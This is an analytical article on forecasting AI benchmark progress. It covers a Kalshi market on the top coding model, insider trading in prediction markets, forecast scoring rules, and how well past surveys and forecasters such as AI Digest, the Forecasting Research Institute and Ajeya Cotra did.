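Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* contract pays $1 if the chosen company has the top coding model on LiveBench, a public leaderboard, at 10 a.m. New York time on a set date. Tied companies share the dollar. On 10 June, Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* showed Anthropic at 62%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 6% for 31 December 2026.

On 27 August, Anthropic's price was still close to 60 cents. *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), from the Taiwanese business news service 商傳媒, compared that price with the forecasts of a panel of eight. The panel's median forecast was 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboard at the time with 85.99, two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had four of the top six models. Seven of the eight panellists thought a new OpenAI model under its Codex coding brand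 was the most likely thing to change the odds.

The 25-point gap is large enough that, if the panel was right, a bet against Anthropic costing about 40 cents would return 65 cents on average. But 商傳媒 describes the panellists only as experts from different fields and doesn't name them, so nobody can check their record. Traders may have given too much weight to the current leader, or the panel may have expected too much from a model OpenAI hadn't announced.

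The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a Kalshi contract would win, in which case all nine contracts on offer would pay nothing. This was a real possibility because Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was in fifth place with a modified version of another company's model. By the panel's estimate, the nine contracts were therefore worth 90.5 cents together. Someone who bought them all for 95 cents, thinking that one had to win, would have lost 4.5 cents on average. For the same reason, scaling the nine prices up to total 100% would overstate every listed company's chances.

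### Traders who already know the score

People inside an AI company can learn a model's score weeks before the public. The closest documented case of alleged betting on such inside information involves Google search data rather than a benchmark. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer who had allegedly used an internal tool to see the company's unpublished list of 2025 search trends. National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks* puts his alleged profit on more than 20 Polymarket contracts at about $1.2 million, and ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026) also covers the charges. The National Law Review article lists product-release dates among the confidential information that could give employees an edge, and unreleased benchmark scores would fit that description.

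One view is that such trades make prices more accurate. Hanson's formula raises the price when people buy because buyers probably know something. If an employee who has seen the result moves a contract from 60% to 99%, everyone else gets a better forecast. With b at $100, she earns $50, which the sponsor in effect pays for the information. In an order book, the money comes from other traders, who may stop trading if they keep losing to insiders. That would leave fewer people to correct ordinary pricing errors.

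The head of enforcement at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US event contracts, says insider trading does have victims, the people whose information the trader stole, according to National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that open trading records make offenders easier to catch. In The Block's *'You're committing crime in broad daylight'* (2026), he says about 100 people reported suspicious trades within minutes when a former congressman bet on his own attendance at a speech.

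Whether a trade is legal depends on whether the trader broke a duty to the owner of the information. An employee who bets on her company's secret score probably has, but a company that bets on its own model may not have, since it owns the information. Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) notes that some exchanges ban more trading than regulators could prosecute. Solflare's rules for the coding contract exclude LiveBench's employees and anyone with important non-public information about the rankings, which would include a company betting on its own model.

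## Scoring the forecasts and checking calibration

Anyone who doesn't already know the model's score has to wait for the result to judge a forecast. The line, the odds and the full distribution each need a separate measure, and a forecast can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four measures and one example

The forecaster who raised her line from 70% to 72% after a rumour about model size had a standard deviation of 8 points. If the model scores 77%, her absolute error, the distance between her line and the result, is 5 points. The plain trend forecast of 70% has an error of 7 points. Absolute error suits a betting line because the line is a median, and the median minimizes expected absolute error. For time horizons, a ratio is better, because a forecast of 20 hours is then off by the same factor of two whether the result is 10 hours or 40.

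The Brier score grades the probability of a yes-or-no event:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. It penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost exactly 1, while their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. The logarithmic score is therefore the better test of forecasts at long odds, but giving a probability of 0% to even one event that happens results in a score of minus infinity.

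The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

F(x) is the probability she gave to a score of x or less, and y is the actual score. 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 when x is at least y, and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. The result is in the same units as the benchmark, and lower is better. If a forecast puts all its probability on one score, the result is its absolute error.

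The table adds an overconfident forecaster who also sets the line at 72%, but with a standard deviation of only 2 points.

| Result: 77% | Trend (70 ± 8) | Her forecast (72 ± 8) | Overconfident (72 ± 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance given to over 75% | 27% | 35% | 7% |
| Brier score, over 75% | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Logarithmic score, over 75% | −1.32 | −1.04 | −2.71 |
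| Brier score, over 80% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| CRPS | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 |

She beats the trend on CRPS by about a quarter. On the 80% threshold alone she scores worst of the three, because she gave the highest probability to something that didn't happen. A forecaster who picks the threshold after seeing the result can usually find one on which she scores well. Her win over the trend is also fragile, because with equal spreads the line nearer the result always gets the better CRPS, and any result under 71% would have favoured the trend.

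Checking calibration takes many forecasts. About 80% of results should fall inside a forecaster's 80% ranges. Her 80% range here runs from 62% to 82% and contains the result, while the overconfident forecaster's runs from 69% to 75% and misses it. Counting hits is not enough, because anyone can hit exactly 80% by giving a range of 0 to 100% on four questions and an absurd one on the fifth. CRPS guards against this by penalizing needlessly wide ranges.

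### Early contests on MATH and MMLU

The first large public test of benchmark forecasts went badly. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, where people predicted the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year up to 2025. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score at the time was 6.9%, the forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. For MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results were above the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasts for the other two benchmarks, which tested vision, were within 4 points of the results. Progress on one of these, a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images, was slower than forecast.

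The size of the forecast error on MATH depended on a single day. A model called Minerva set the record of 50.3%, which its developers published on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been about 6 points too high.

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scores the forecasts he had registered for June 2023. The MATH result landed at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's results should be spread evenly across the percentiles, so two results near the middle are consistent with good calibration but also with ranges that were too wide. He judged Metaculus's forecasts about as good as his own, and ranked AI experts above both Hypermind and superforecasters (generalists with strong track records).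 These rankings are based on only two benchmarks, and for some groups he had to use Metaculus's later forecasts for 2024 in place of results.

He also checked his reasoning. For MATH he had listed improvements that might add 14 points, and the score rose by about 18. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, and accounting for this would have raised his forecast. He had also overlooked the chance that the next record-holder would have less specialised mathematics training than Minerva, which would have lowered it. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a forecast can be accurate even when the reasoning behind it is flawed.

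The experts and superforecasters took part in a 169-person tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
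| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The average logarithmic score was about −2.6 for the superforecasters and −1.6 for the experts. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including those on climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. Few of the 38 questions were about AI benchmarks, so this doesn't prove that a trend line beats a good AI forecaster, but anyone who claims skill should report how the trend rule did on the same questions.

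### AI Digest's survey on 2025

Forecasters did much better in the survey that AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents came mostly through posts on X and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% of them claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. As a group, the respondents therefore took fast progress more seriously than a random sample of researchers would.

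They predicted the best score on each of five benchmarks at the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems, the code a model starts from scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start (after o3) | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
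| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

The last column uses the score after OpenAI announced o3, if such a score exists. All five median forecasts beat a forecast of no change. The margin on SWE-bench Verified was small if the no-change forecast starts from o3's score, with the median off by 7 points and the no-change forecast off by 9.

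Epoch AI looked for the causes of the Cybench miss in the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote. Many had not extended the existing trend and simply said that the benchmark looked hard. Others let doubts about publication lower their forecasts of ability, because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, which invite scrutiny. The size of the miss is also a little uncertain. In her own review of the survey for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra notes that the result covers only 39 of the 40 tasks, each worth over 2.5 points. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39, which gives the same 82%.

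Respondents expected a high score on SWE-bench Verified because reasoning models are well suited to programming, companies train hard for this benchmark, and scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI's reviewer agrees with all three reasons and finds the shortfall puzzling. He doubts that faulty problems held scores near 80%, since other analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10%. But he also found that all the models Epoch AI had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, so the median forecast of 88% required one model to solve slightly more than all of them combined. Some respondents had probably applied the S-shaped curve without considering where it would level off.

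The near-perfect FrontierMath median was partly luck. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the final result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. The median of all the forecasts was 40%. If more of them had come before the announcement, the overall median would have been less accurate.

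The updated baseline was not quite comparable either, because the 24% was OpenAI's own figure and the final result came from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was about 18.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, AI Digest changed the reference score several weeks after the survey opened, and some people evidently still reasoned from the old score of 55%. That should have lowered the median forecast, but the median was still too high.

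Timing also affects individual rankings. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 who answered before o3, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. A leaderboard that ignores forecast dates partly rewards people for answering late. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), AI Digest's interim report, therefore compares forecasts from before and after o3.

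Respondents could also give 80% ranges. The share of ranges that contained the result was 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average, weighted by the number of ranges, was 81%, almost exactly the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, so the OSWorld share may be out of date. Fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave a usable range, and they may have been the ones who had thought hardest about their uncertainty.

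### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest's follow-up survey closed on 25 January 2026. It asks about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. AI Digest does not appear to have published the medians, and questions that run to 31 December can't be scored yet. For one question, the doubling time of METR's time horizon, prices on a matching Manifold market are a rough substitute for the survey median. In a copy of the market from 8 March, the median was about 3.9 months.

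Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public already look too low. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

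The 80% horizon had already passed the public's median forecast and was less than 20 minutes short of the experts', with almost eight months left. If it doubled only every 196 days, METR's long-run pace for the 50% horizon, it would grow from 3.1 hours at Mythos's announcement in April to about 8 hours by the end of December. The same panel's median expert expected 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Respondents may have taken the 1.5-hour baseline as the current state of the art, although Anthropic had announced a much stronger model two weeks before the survey opened. The final score still depends on what METR publishes by the end of the year and whether results from its new tasks count.

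The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, proved wrong even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

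A reader's comment under that report makes the miss look less dramatic. The test set had only 15 problems, so 14% meant about two solved and 33% meant five. When the institute asked the question, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 was clearly better than that, but one problem more or less would change its score by almost 7 points. With so few problems, the best of many models is also likely to have been lucky. The experts were still wrong, because they were asked about the best score and should have allowed for that luck.

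### Cotra's 24 hours, and the METR staff poll

Cotra came third in AI Digest's survey, although her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. In January, she forecast the best time horizon of 2026, giving a median of 24 hours and a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. This forecast is hard to score because her 80th percentile was a guess at the true horizon, which she expected would be too long in that case for METR to measure precisely. If METR had reported only "more than 16 hours" in December, nobody could have told whether the result was above or below her median.

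Her ECI forecast in the same post implied a longer time horizon than she predicted. She expected the best ECI score to rise from 154 to 169 over the year, close to its recent pace of 15.5 points. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that rise means three doublings, which would take the 4 hours 49 minutes that METR then gave for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 39 hours. The rule is rough, and different companies' models held the two records. But comparing her two medians would have shown that she was either optimistic about the ECI or cautious about the time horizon.

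She was working at METR by the time she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in March. Her evidence, given in Planned Obsolescence, was that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and that AI agents had finished some very precisely specified projects that would take people weeks. The revision was a change of mind rather than a measured error, because the forecast was for December and the best horizon METR had published was 12 hours, half of her January median.

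The measured result so far is closer to her January forecast than to her March one. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, her January median was too low by a factor of 1.7 and her March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. This may change because the year isn't over, and her March guess was explicitly about what METR would find if it could measure such long horizons on its old kind of task.

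In August she graded ten other January forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She had given five tasks about an 80% chance of being possible for AI by year-end, and five harder ones about 20%. AI systems had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, producing a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether they could plan a child's birthday party, and they seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video. Of the harder tasks, they had arguably done only one, producing publishable mathematics, and there was some doubt about whether they could write the paper as well as find the proof. They were still far from being able to organise a wedding.

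She concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her stated probabilities look better than that suggests. By August, with four and a half months left, three of her five 80% predictions had come true, as had one of her five 20% predictions. A well-calibrated forecaster might expect these results at that point. The grading partly required judgement, however, and she relied on help from two AI models, which disagreed about the birthday party.

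METR's own staff were no more aggressive than Cotra. In a poll where about half of the respondents were technical researchers, they gave a 68% chance of a horizon over 16 hours and a 29% chance of one over 32 hours, provided METR still reported something like its current measure. If 40 hours counts as the result, both events happened. The Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.50, an average of 0.30, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to both. But both questions depend on the same number, so this counts as only one miss. Because METR changed its tasks, it is also debatable whether the condition was met, and the staff had put the chance of that sort of problem at about 40%.

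The medians implied by the staff poll, Cotra's January post and Manifold's traders on 1 February were all between 20 and 24 hours. But the forecasters were all looking at the same chart, so if one median was too low, the others probably were too.

### How much a few results can show

The same problem affects the surveys. When OpenAI announced o3, the best scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified jumped together, and anyone who had missed one jump had missed the other. If n forecast errors each have a correlation r with every other one, they carry about as much information on average bias as

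n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent errors. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7. The 684 ranges that respondents gave for AI Digest's five benchmarks are a good sample of what those people believed, but they were tested against only five results from a single year. An 81% hit rate doesn't mean that the same people's ranges would have contained 81% of results in 2022 or 2026.

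Even when results are independent, a forecaster whose 80% ranges are perfectly calibrated has a 12% chance of seeing six or fewer out of ten results fall inside them. Only a handful of models a year set records that could settle such forecasts, so she would need several years to show that her ranges are calibrated, and by then the pace of progress may have changed.

Forecast errors also seem to depend on who answers. In the 2021 contest, the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel, forecasters mostly expected too little progress on language-model benchmarks. AI Digest's respondents, who already believed in fast progress, were too high on one benchmark, about right on two and too low on two. Within that survey, however, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, by a margin that could easily be chance.

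Published forecasts are not a random sample. Cotra reviews her misses in public, but a forecaster who did badly has less reason to write about it than one who did well. A forecast that suddenly looks wrong also attracts more attention than one that is still on track.

The largest gap in this record for someone betting on one named model is that nearly every survey question is about the frontier score. A forecaster can predict that score correctly without knowing which company's model will lead. Gemini 3 Pro produced the RE-Bench result for 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 apparently produced Cybench's. Weak releases also don't affect the frontier score. The adjusted guesses for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex missed in opposite directions, but a frontier question would have captured only the Opus 4.6 miss. Calibrated ranges for the frontier are therefore probably too narrow for a named model, and the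 surveys don't show by how much.

### Benchmark scores and real effects

Some people object that this matters little, because someone can forecast benchmarks well and still know little about what AI will do in the world. AI Digest's survey offers some support for this. Respondents also predicted the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the result, a lower share than for any benchmark. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

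The forecasters gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's own rating of its models' danger would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three rose, for an average Brier score of 0.26, no better than guessing. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended. Forecasts on the Metaculus site show a similar divide between benchmarks and other questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed questions that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had commissioned in 2019. The forecasts beat chance on average, but according to Open Philanthropy, their bias on benchmarks differed significantly from their bias on research publications and computing power, so the benchmark errors would not have shown how to correct the other forecasts.

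The revenue miss is weaker evidence for the objection than it seems, because part of it came from a bad baseline. AI Digest told respondents that revenue was $4.7 billion, a months-old figure for OpenAI, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would give up to $19.2 billion from the correct baseline. That would still have been far too low, since revenue grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI's reviewer suggests that people forecast real-world effects worse partly because they have fewer good data to extrapolate from, so better data could narrow the gap.

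If benchmark gains didn't reflect real usefulness, forecasters who believed in them should have expected too much revenue, but they expected only about half of what the companies earned. Percentages also make benchmark misses look small. On Cybench, the forecasters expected models to fail 38% of tasks and the best one failed 18%, so they were off by about a factor of two, as they were on revenue.

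But revenue is only one real-world effect, and it depends on prices and marketing as well as on what the models can do. RE-Bench tasks are tidy, with quick feedback and little happening at once, so a score above the human reference solution doesn't mean a model can do a researcher's job. Cotra's August review is consistent with this, since models were far ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but roughly where she had expected in planning parties and weddings.
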